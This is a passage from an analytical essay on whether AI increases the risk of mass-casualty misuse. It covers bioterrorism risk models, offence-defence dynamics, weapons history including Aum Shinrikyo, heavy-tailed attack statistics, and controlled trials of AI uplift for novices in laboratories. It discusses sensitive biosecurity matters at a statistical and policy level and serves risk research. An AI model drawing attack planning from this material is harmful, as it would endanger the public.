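The formula also unrealistically gives everyone the same *q*, since the people who gain access last may be quite unlike those who had it first. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report from the research group GovAI, drops this assumption. It estimates the risk that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It divides people into biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else. For each category, it estimates how many could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, and how many would try in a given year.

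Righetti then supposes that AI systems enable a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help with the planning. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, partly because the graduates are less inclined to attack. Righetti puts the yearly rate of attempts at 0.3 per million among the experienced biologists and 0.03 per million among the graduates, though AI help doubles the graduates' rate by making more of them think an attack is worth trying.

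These figures are informed guesses. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher estimate is 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. They mostly agreed with Righetti about the direction and rough size of the change, although the level of risk remains very uncertain.

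Past attacks give another way to estimate *q*. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extrapolates from deaths in earlier terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If that pattern holds, an attack has about a 14 in a million chance of killing more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that large leading to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. This estimate uses a real record, but the attackers in it had only the tools of their time, so the method leaves out the effect of better tools, which is what worries Bostrom and Righetti.

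Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare the danger from the many people with few resources to the danger from the few with great resources. They treat a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assume that an attacker's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is low for the weak, climbs steeply and then levels off for the strong. They also assume that power follows a power law, with many weak actors and very few strong ones.

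On these assumptions, the likely perpetrator of an attack is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Suppose 100,000 amateurs, each with a 10 per cent chance of completing each step, and ten state programmes, each with a 90 per cent chance, all attempt an attack. With six steps, the expected number of successes is about 5.3 for the programmes and 0.1 for the amateurs. With four steps, it is about 6.6 for the programmes and ten for the amateurs. Removing two steps increases the programmes' expected successes by about a quarter and the amateurs' a hundredfold. A technology that lets people skip steps can therefore change who the main threat is, even if it is of little use to actors who are already capable.

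Sandberg and Nelson add that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is vastly harder than the others. Whether a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, which no laboratory can reproduce, so nobody can predict from its design how it will behave outside one. Montague thinks neither better biotechnology nor AI removes this obstacle, because neither supplies the missing information about the real environment. He concludes that only a well-funded programme intended to do harm could produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe, and that governments should look for such programmes instead of restricting large numbers of biologists.

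Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors pose most of the danger. Their abstract reports nearly the opposite. They actually disagree about whether the chain of steps could ever become short and easy enough for amateurs to pose more danger than states. If Montague is right about the hardest step, an AI system that makes all the others easy adds much less danger than one would estimate by simply counting users. But his argument covers only new organisms. For known diseases, he relies on existing vaccines and experience to contain an outbreak.

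### Defenders with a head start

The formula's last assumption is that nobody defends against attacks. If defences stop a share *d* of attacks that would otherwise succeed, *q* becomes *q* × (1 − *d*). With 10 million people and the original *q* of one in a million, defences that stop 90 per cent of attacks still leave a yearly risk of 63 per cent. To bring the risk back to 9.5 per cent, as in the 100,000-person case, defences would have to stop 99 per cent of attacks, because a hundred times as many people have access.

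Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on who gets new capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this for AI. "Compute" is the computing power that goes into training a system. If a developer spends *i* dollars on it, better chips determine how many calculations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and better algorithms determine how well a system trained with that many calculations performs. The performance *p* is therefore

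*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, so those who already spend the most move further ahead (the performance effect).

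Suppose a dangerous capability appears above a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By then the biggest spender has a better system. In the earlier formula, the access effect increases *N* for any given capability, and the performance effect gives the leaders a chance to increase *d* before *N* becomes large. They might use a more advanced system to find and repair security holes before people with weaker systems can exploit them.

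Pilz and his co-authors describe several ways this head start could disappear. A leader may release an open-weight model, which gives people a system they could never have afforded to train. Spies may steal a model's weights. A developer may also discover that its system has a dangerous capability only after the public has the system. Some fields have a ceiling on useful performance, so the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. Growing budgets helped leaders stay ahead, at least until 2023, when training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, compared with about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020.

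Better systems also don't help defenders equally in every field. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reviewed how the balance between attack and defence changes as investment grows. Pilz and colleagues report that the result varied a great deal across military scenarios, and that some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour attack. They suspect that biology may also favour attack, since even an excellent protein predictor may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker predictor.

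Growing investment by both attackers and defenders can also help the attackers at first and the defenders later. Suppose a program has a fixed number of security holes, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds a share *x* of the holes, and the defenders repair all those they find, the attackers can use a share *x* × (1 − *x*). That share is 9 per cent when each side finds 10 per cent of the holes, 25 per cent when each finds half, and 9 per cent again when each finds 90 per cent. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attackers until each side finds half the holes, and helps the defenders after that. This is a reason to expect AI to make software less safe before it makes it safer. But the argument only works if repairs reach every user, and there may not be a similar turning point for attacks on human bodies, which are much harder to repair.

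### Mistakes

A model of mistakes can leave out the apocalyptic residual, because mistakes don't require malice. Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the error rate and the harm per error. Suppose people use an AI system a million times a year, it makes one error in every 1,000 uses, and each error does one unit of harm. The total is 1,000 units a year. Now suppose a better system replaces it. Uses rise to 100 million a year, errors fall to one in 10,000, and each error does ten times as much harm because people trust the system with more important work. The system now makes 10,000 errors a year, which do 100,000 units of harm, 100 times as much as before.

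The system has become ten times more reliable, yet total harm has grown a hundredfold. To hold the total steady, the error rate would have had to fall to one in a million. Harm per use has not changed, because errors are ten times rarer but ten times worse. The whole increase comes from people using the system a hundred times more often, presumably because it is useful to them. If each use does at least as much good as before, the benefits have also grown at least a hundredfold. The example gives a good reason to expect more accidents in total as AI spreads, but it does not show that AI's harms have grown relative to its benefits.

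This formula treats 10,000 errors as equally bad however they are spread over time, but copies of one AI system may all make the same error at once. Hospitals or banks that could deal with 10,000 failures over a year might not survive the same number in an afternoon. The error rate and the harm per error may also be connected, because people stop checking a system that rarely fails and start giving it riskier jobs. But each small error is also a chance to find a fault and fix it, so the error rate should fall with experience.

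Learning from errors is impossible if the first one is fatal. Bostrom gives the example of the American nuclear programme, whose scientists worried before the first atomic bomb test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. In 1954 they calculated that another bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that they got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. A mistake like igniting the atmosphere would not require wide access or frequent use, because a single use by a handful of experts would be enough.

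### Nielsen's assessment and other objections

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls Bostrom's paper important and takes its hypothesis seriously, but notes that nobody can test it in the usual way because it is a claim about all possible future technologies, and people will only ever explore a few of them. Even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The danger of a technology also depends on what else exists. For example, fire is much less of a threat where there are fire-resistant materials and fire brigades.

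Nielsen still thinks that knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons would all have seemed unlikely to anyone who did not yet understand them. He imagines a planet with magnesium sands and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd until they had learned a lot of chemistry. By then, it would be easy to start a fire that consumed the planet, though he has not done the detailed calculations. He also describes the opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make disaster nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks many technology enthusiasts take this view for granted. That criticism seems fair, although the magnesium planet shows only that a vulnerable world is conceivable, not how likely ours is to be one.

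In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computers. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these. This is a serious objection to treating *q* × *N* as already rising. It has less force against Bostrom, whose black ball could arrive without a trend before it. Hanson also worries that planning around very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

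In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random. Engineers develop technologies from earlier ones in steps they can explain, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous technologies and avoid drawing the black balls. Bostrom partly allows for this. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that give clues to their colour, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. A good map would make that advice easier to follow, but the urn is about surprising discoveries, which are the hardest to map.

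Ćirković's other objection is that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Experiences turn people into mass murderers, and he proposes that totalitarian rule accounts for a significant fraction of them. His main illustration comes from a novel, so it is weak evidence, but the point about *q* is good and bears on Bostrom's remedy. To protect a vulnerable world against individuals, Bostrom considers fitting everyone with a device that transmits video and sound. AI would check the recordings, and officials would review anything that looked suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If heavy surveillance radicalises people, as Ćirković fears, it would increase the number who want to attack while reducing the number who can. Nielsen calls the proposal an extreme solution and suspects there are other ways out, though he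 also asks whether people could design surveillance that protects their freedom.

In a later talk, Nielsen applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence. He argues that the fundamental danger is that it would give people more power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI escapes control. He therefore thinks people who find a rogue AI implausible have been too quick to dismiss the risk of extinction. In his view, the best counterargument is that society adapts. People mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear, and for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands in which existing institutions largely coped. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term but to become much harder to defend later, because superintelligence might quickly uncover dangers that would otherwise have taken centuries to find.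 How well society can adapt therefore depends on how much time it has between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads to the public.

Even so, Nielsen does not give present harms lower priority. In the 2023 notes, he calls it a terrible mistake for people who worry about long-term risks to dismiss short-term ones. He doubts that anyone unwilling to work hard on immediate harms from AI can be trusted to handle the long-term ones.

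## What the history of weapons shows

The long record of weapon use allows a literal test of the analogy. On the whole, crude weapons have done more harm than powerful ones. But few people have ever held the most powerful weapons, and when researchers compare similar attacks with different weapons, the stronger weapon kills more people.

### Machetes in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide is probably the best case for the analogy. In about a hundred days from April 1994, soldiers, militias and thousands of ordinary people killed between 500,000 and 800,000 Tutsi and Hutu opponents of the regime, according to *Machetes and Firearms* (Verwimp, 2006). But Pambazuka News' *Rwanda* reports an official census of just over a million dead, and the political scientist Omar Shahabudin McDoom notes that two other scholars once put the toll somewhere between 250,000 and 890,000.

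Verwimp worked from a list that IBUKA, the survivors' organisation, compiled in Kibuye, a Rwandan prefecture. About 200 interviewers visited surviving families and recorded 59,050 Tutsi victims and, in most cases, the weapon that killed them. Machetes killed 53 per cent, clubs 17 per cent, and guns and grenades together about 16 per cent. Kibuye had only 7 per cent of the country's population, so these shares may not hold elsewhere. If they do, then even on Verwimp's lower estimate of the national toll, machetes and clubs killed roughly 350,000 people, more than the atomic bombs killed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

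The killers relied on machetes partly because the regime could not get enough guns. In 1991 the army's chief of staff proposed a gun for every ten households. When he realised firearms were scarce, he proposed teaching civilians to use machetes, spears, and bows and arrows. In a 1984 survey, 83 per cent of rural households already owned a machete.

Where the killers did have guns, they used them to kill large groups quickly. Verwimp defines a massacre as at least 100 deaths in one place in less than three days. Massacre victims were about 30 percentage points more likely to die by firearm than other victims, and in several massacres firearms caused 60 to 80 per cent of the deaths. In Gatwaro football stadium, soldiers and militiamen fired into a trapped crowd until they ran out of ammunition. Elsewhere they apparently saved bullets for people who might resist. Firearms killed 20 to 25 per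 cent of victims in their early twenties, but about 10 per cent of those in their late fifties.

So crude weapons can kill on an enormous scale if enough people use them. Recruiting enough people took a great deal of organisation. The organisers paid participants, promised them jobs and land, and broadcast incitements to kill from the capital. The bombing of Hiroshima also depended on a huge state programme, but a single aircraft dropped the bomb. The need to persuade thousands of others to join in is one of the main protections against people who want to kill on this scale, and a stronger weapon removes it.

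### Guns and nuclear weapons since 1945

Small arms have killed far more people since 1945 than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons put together. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, according to most estimates, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1945, perhaps tens of thousands, most of them in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. The known toll from biological weapons is tiny. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and at least 66 people died in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 after a military plant accidentally leaked anthrax.

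By comparison, *Global Mortality From Firearms, 1990–2016*, a 2018 study in the medical journal JAMA, estimated that guns killed about 250,000 people in 2016, not counting wars. About a quarter of these deaths were suicides. Even without the suicides, two years at that rate would kill more people than the other three kinds of weapon have killed since 1945, excluding cancers from nuclear test fallout, whose number is disputed.

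Death tolls are strong evidence of which weapons have killed the most people, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous each weapon is. A weapon's total toll is the number of times people use it multiplied by the average number of deaths per use. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that the world had about a billion firearms at the end of 2017. Nine governments hold all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, under heavy guard. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, though some governments have broken them. The nuclear toll is low because there have been only two nuclear attacks, though each killed tens of thousands of people.

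The long peace between nuclear powers does not show that the risk of nuclear war was small. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. Guns have killed more people than nuclear weapons, but a single large nuclear war would have reversed that.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons by starting early and spending heavily, and it helped that bomb material is very hard to make. The record is therefore no reason to ignore a powerful weapon until many people have it. Critics could fairly reply that it still supports their view, because governments did control the most dangerous weapons and this left guns as the larger problem.

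### The same attack with a stronger weapon

To find out how much the weapon itself matters, researchers need to compare attackers with similar intentions. Franklin Zimring, an American legal scholar, tried this in 1968 with police records of knife and gun attacks in Chicago. In *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* he found that gun attacks were about five times as likely to kill as knife attacks. One objection is that people who are set on killing choose guns. Zimring argued that both kinds of attack arose from similar quarrels between similar people, but police records can't establish what the attackers intended.

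In 1972 Zimring therefore compared shootings with one another. Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, report that he found fatal and non-fatal shootings very similar in their circumstances and the people involved. In many cases a small change in the bullet's path would have killed a survivor. But victims were more likely to die when the gun had a larger calibre, meaning it fired a wider bullet. Zimring called this effect of the weapon itself "instrumentality".

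Braga and Cook repeated the work with better data. They used Boston police files on criminal shootings from 2010 to 2014 to compare almost all the people who died with a random sample of those who survived. Investigators had identified the calibre in 367 cases. The researchers estimated how calibre affected the odds of death (the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors), allowing for the victim's sex, race, age and criminal history, the neighbourhood, and whether the shooting happened indoors.

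| Calibre | Survivors in sample | Deaths in sample | Odds of death against small calibre, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (.22 to .32) | 38 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium (.38, .380 and 9 mm) | 113 | 100 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Large (.357 Magnum and above) | 33 | 60 | 3.0 | 4.54 |

Braga and Cook estimate that if every attacker had used a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed, Boston would have had 39.5 per cent fewer gun homicides. They think replacing guns with knives or clubs would plausibly save even more lives.

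Their conclusion depends on calibre being unrelated to how badly the attacker wanted to kill. They found no significant link between calibre and the motive for the attack, the number of shots, or the number and location of wounds, as one would expect if the guns had been assigned at random. This is good evidence, but not as good as a real experiment. The unadjusted odds, which can be worked out from their counts, support the same conclusion but are noticeably lower than the adjusted ones. Adjustment shouldn't make that much difference if calibre was close to random. The attacker's persistence may also matter, since 65 per cent of those who died had more than one wound, compared with 27 per cent of the survivors.

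A critic could accept all this and still argue that people without guns would find another way to kill. Braga and Cook cite a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that asked gun policy experts what share of the gun homicides prevented by a policy would happen by other means instead. The median estimate was 90 per cent among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20 per cent among those who favoured restrictive ones. The Boston study can't settle this disagreement about what attackers do when they lose access to a weapon. But it suggests that a modest increase in a handgun's power makes an ordinary shooting considerably more deadly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that danger lies only in people.

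Attacks can also become rarer and deadlier at the same time. According to *Situational and Victim Correlates of Increased Case Fatality Rates in Los Angeles*, hospital data show that the number of gun assault victims in California fell between 2005 and 2019, while the share who died rose steadily. The hospital study did not look into the causes, so more powerful guns are only one possible explanation.

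### Two school attacks on one day

On 14 December 2012 a man with a knife attacked a primary school in Chenpeng, a village in central China. He wounded 23 children and an elderly woman, and all of them survived. Later that day a man with a semi-automatic rifle attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut and killed 20 children and six adults. People often cite the two attacks together as proof that the weapons account for the difference in deaths.

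The two attacks illustrate the difference Zimring measured, but they can't prove it. The attackers may have had different aims, and the victims may have differed in how quickly they could escape or get to a hospital. More importantly, people remember this pair because the outcomes were so different. In Japan, a man with a knife killed eight children at a school in Osaka in 2001, and another killed 19 residents of a care home in Sagamihara in 2016. Some school shootings kill nobody, and pairing one of those with the Osaka attack would seem to show that knives are deadlier than guns. Comparing hundreds of attacks, as Zimring did and as Braga and Cook did, avoids this problem because unusual attacks have much less influence on the result.

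### A cult with money and scientists

More powerful weapons are more dangerous only if the attacker can make them work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had unusually good resources for making chemical and biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* through interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes its findings on the biological programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

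The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Its chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university, according to a US Senate staff report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

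Yet the biological programme apparently made no one ill. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released large quantities of the product in and around Tokyo, including near the parliament and the Imperial Palace. One member fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He doubts that it could have grown the bacteria, protected its own members or spread the result effectively even if it had one. He particularly emphasizes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that the cult's virologist lacked for bacteria. Asahara, the cult's leader, blamed the failures on American warnings about bioterrorism, which he decided were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

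The cult's chemical programme went better. In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Center for a New American Security, 2011), Danzig explains that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, trying to kill judges in a case involving the cult. It released sarin again on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Fox News' *Study* reports eight dead in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 6,000 injured in Tokyo. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts the number injured in Tokyo at just under 3,800.

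Years of work and millions of dollars led to only about 20 deaths. Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, thinks a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than the subway attack. The Oklahoma City bombing a month later supports his view. Two men with no laboratory and very little money built the truck bomb, which killed 168 people.

Critics of speculative risks can therefore point to Aum as a group with money, scientists and the will to kill that still did less damage than a crude bomb. Their opponents can answer that Aum mainly lacked skill, so a technology that supplied it would have made the group far more dangerous. These arguments are compatible and differ only on how much of the missing skill a technology could supply, which can't be judged from the Aum case. Bleek's account suggests caution about large estimates, because the cult faced several obstacles in a row and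 solving the first would not have solved the rest. But he blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might need less help. Danzig compares such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who may hit several empty chambers before a loaded one.

The case also supports the idea that crude violence and mass destruction are stages of one problem. Members of Aum's inner circle strangled a man who wanted to leave and murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Within a few years, some of the same people were trying to poison a city. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for members to leave. The authorities missed several chances to stop them. When neighbours complained about a foul smell during one of the anthrax releases, the police collected samples but had them tested only after the subway attack. A more vigorous response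 to the cult's ordinary crimes might well have prevented that attack. That is a good reason to take present misuse seriously, even for someone who worries mainly about a future catastrophe.

### Why past averages mislead

A record of many small attacks can make a danger look milder than it is. Deaths per terrorist attack are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large attacks are rare but much more common than they would be if deaths varied the way adult height does, with no one ten times as tall as the average. Some attacks kill hundreds of times as many people as the average attack.

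Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch measured this in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), using attacks around the world since 1968. They found that above a certain size, deaths roughly follow a power law. If *m* is the number of deaths at which the pattern starts, the share of these attacks that kill at least *x* times *m* people is about

*x*^−1.4

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. The formula also implies that the 4 per cent of attacks that kill at least ten times *m* people cause about 40 per cent of the deaths.

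The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest in the data. In a 2013 paper, Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated that a record like that of 1968 to 2007 had an 11 to 35 per cent chance of including at least one attack that large. It was therefore unlikely but not extraordinary, and anyone who had treated the worst earlier attack as the upper limit would have greatly underestimated how deadly an attack could be. The hijackers killed so many people because their small blades gave them control of airliners, which suggests that the harm a crude weapon can do depends partly on what powerful technology is within reach.

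Heavy tails make observed averages unreliable. Suppose a danger kills 10 people every year and also has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000. Its true average is 110 deaths a year. But there is a 74 per cent chance that the large event won't happen in 30 years, in which case the recorded average is 10. If it happens once, the recorded average is about 343. Most people who judge the danger from a 30-year record will therefore underestimate it, and the rest will greatly overestimate it.

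Wars show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson counted deaths from human violence between about 1820 and 1950, from single murders to world wars. The two world wars accounted for about 36 million of some 59 million deaths, more than all the other violence combined. The next largest group was incidents that killed one to three people, with nearly 10 million deaths, so critics are right that everyday violence adds up.

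None of this makes extinction likely. An attack that killed everyone would have to be more than 2 million times as deadly as those of 11 September, and by Clauset's formula it would be about a billion times as rare. The formula is unreliable that far beyond the data, so this estimate could be too high or too low.

Whether large or small attacks deserve priority depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. For terrorism in general, a tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack 25 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds less than half as much expected harm as the step before, and smaller attacks matter more in total. For biological and chemical terrorism, the estimate described earlier from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* has a factor of only about three, so each step up adds more than three times as much expected harm as the last, and the largest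 attacks matter most. That estimate is far less certain because it relies on far fewer deadly attacks. But if it is even roughly right, critics who generalise from knives and guns to every kind of weapon are wrong about biological and chemical ones.

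## Controlled trials of what AI adds to an unskilled person's ability

Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons partly because its members lacked practical skill. Researchers can test directly whether an AI system supplies such skill by measuring *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it. The larger the uplift, the stronger the reply to the weapons comparison, and the weaker the critics' claim that the person matters more than the tool.

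### How an uplift trial works

Someone who has tried a task once is no longer new to it, so researchers compare two groups instead of testing the same people with and without AI. They recruit people who lack the relevant skill and randomly choose who gets the AI. In a large enough trial, the groups should then be alike in everything else, including talent and determination. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the AI, and the researchers would mistake the effect of their motivation for the effect of the AI.

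The control group gets ordinary internet access, because an attacker already has that. Comparing AI users with people who had nothing at all would credit the AI with everything a search engine can find. The researchers also choose one main measure of success before they see any results. If they measured twenty outcomes and picked one afterwards, they would often find an apparent effect even if the AI had none.

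Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference. If 6 per cent of people succeed with the internet and 12 per cent with AI, AI doubles the success rate, but only six more people in every hundred succeed.

RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024. RAND had 15 teams write plans for a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet, the rest using only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports RAND's result as "no significant uplift", with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap between the two groups at least as large as the one RAND found about 64 per cent of the time. RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

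OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks about biological threats, and gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with AI and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the tasks involved no laboratory work.

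### 153 novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use the internet, and the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

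The tasks imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers had registered in advance that they would measure success by whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

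These numbers surprised almost everyone. The table compares them with the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial, and with predictions from a survey of subject experts and of forecasters with strong track records.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
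| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

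Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the AI was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the null result rules out

A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, does not establish that the difference is zero. Hong and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. This is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6 per cent, the interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6 to 17 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them, but are hard to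 reconcile with AI quadrupling them.

The ratios that the researchers and forecasters expected, 2.15 and 2.25, both lie inside this interval. The trial clearly refuted their expectations of how many novices would finish the work, but with only nine successes in total, it provided much weaker evidence about how far AI multiplies that number. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

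The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. Since they chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, it deserves less trust than the main result. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would also be a mistake, because the same model gives only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together.

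Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading for models of mid-2025, and it counts against the more alarming claims people were making about them.

A small effect is another matter. If AI enabled one more novice in every hundred to finish the work, that would be 10,000 more people in every million. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 7.6 per cent, a trial would need roughly 10,000 participants in each group. Models of catastrophe in which access matters a great deal can therefore turn on effects that no affordable trial would notice. (Very few of those extra people would want to hurt anyone, of course.)

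The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attack would be harder in these respects. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and would probably be more determined than an undergraduate paid by the hour.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

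The effect of better models depends on why so few people succeeded. If the obstacle is the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked, better models may not help much, because text is a poor way to teach manual skills. If the models gave bad advice, better ones should help more.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the AI group's notebooks and conversations, concentrating on the DNA-assembly task, which begins with planning that anyone can do on a computer. They found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded at the bench. The original coding had suggested that 56 people got the planning right, which implied a success rate about half as high and made poor bench skills look like the main problem. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had gone on to use a wrong plan.

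Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions less well. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

This is a good reason to expect newer models to have a larger effect, but it doesn't measure that effect. The people who planned correctly may also have been the most able, in which case 41 per cent overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill still looks like a serious obstacle, though a smaller one than the trial's headline result suggested.

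### Why a model's score is not a person's uplift

Novices gain far more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The low end of that interval is almost equal to the high end of Hong and colleagues' interval. The two results are compatible because answering questions about laboratory work is a different task from doing it.

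The ratio also makes the improvement look more impressive than the underlying scores do. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices using AI still got most answers wrong.

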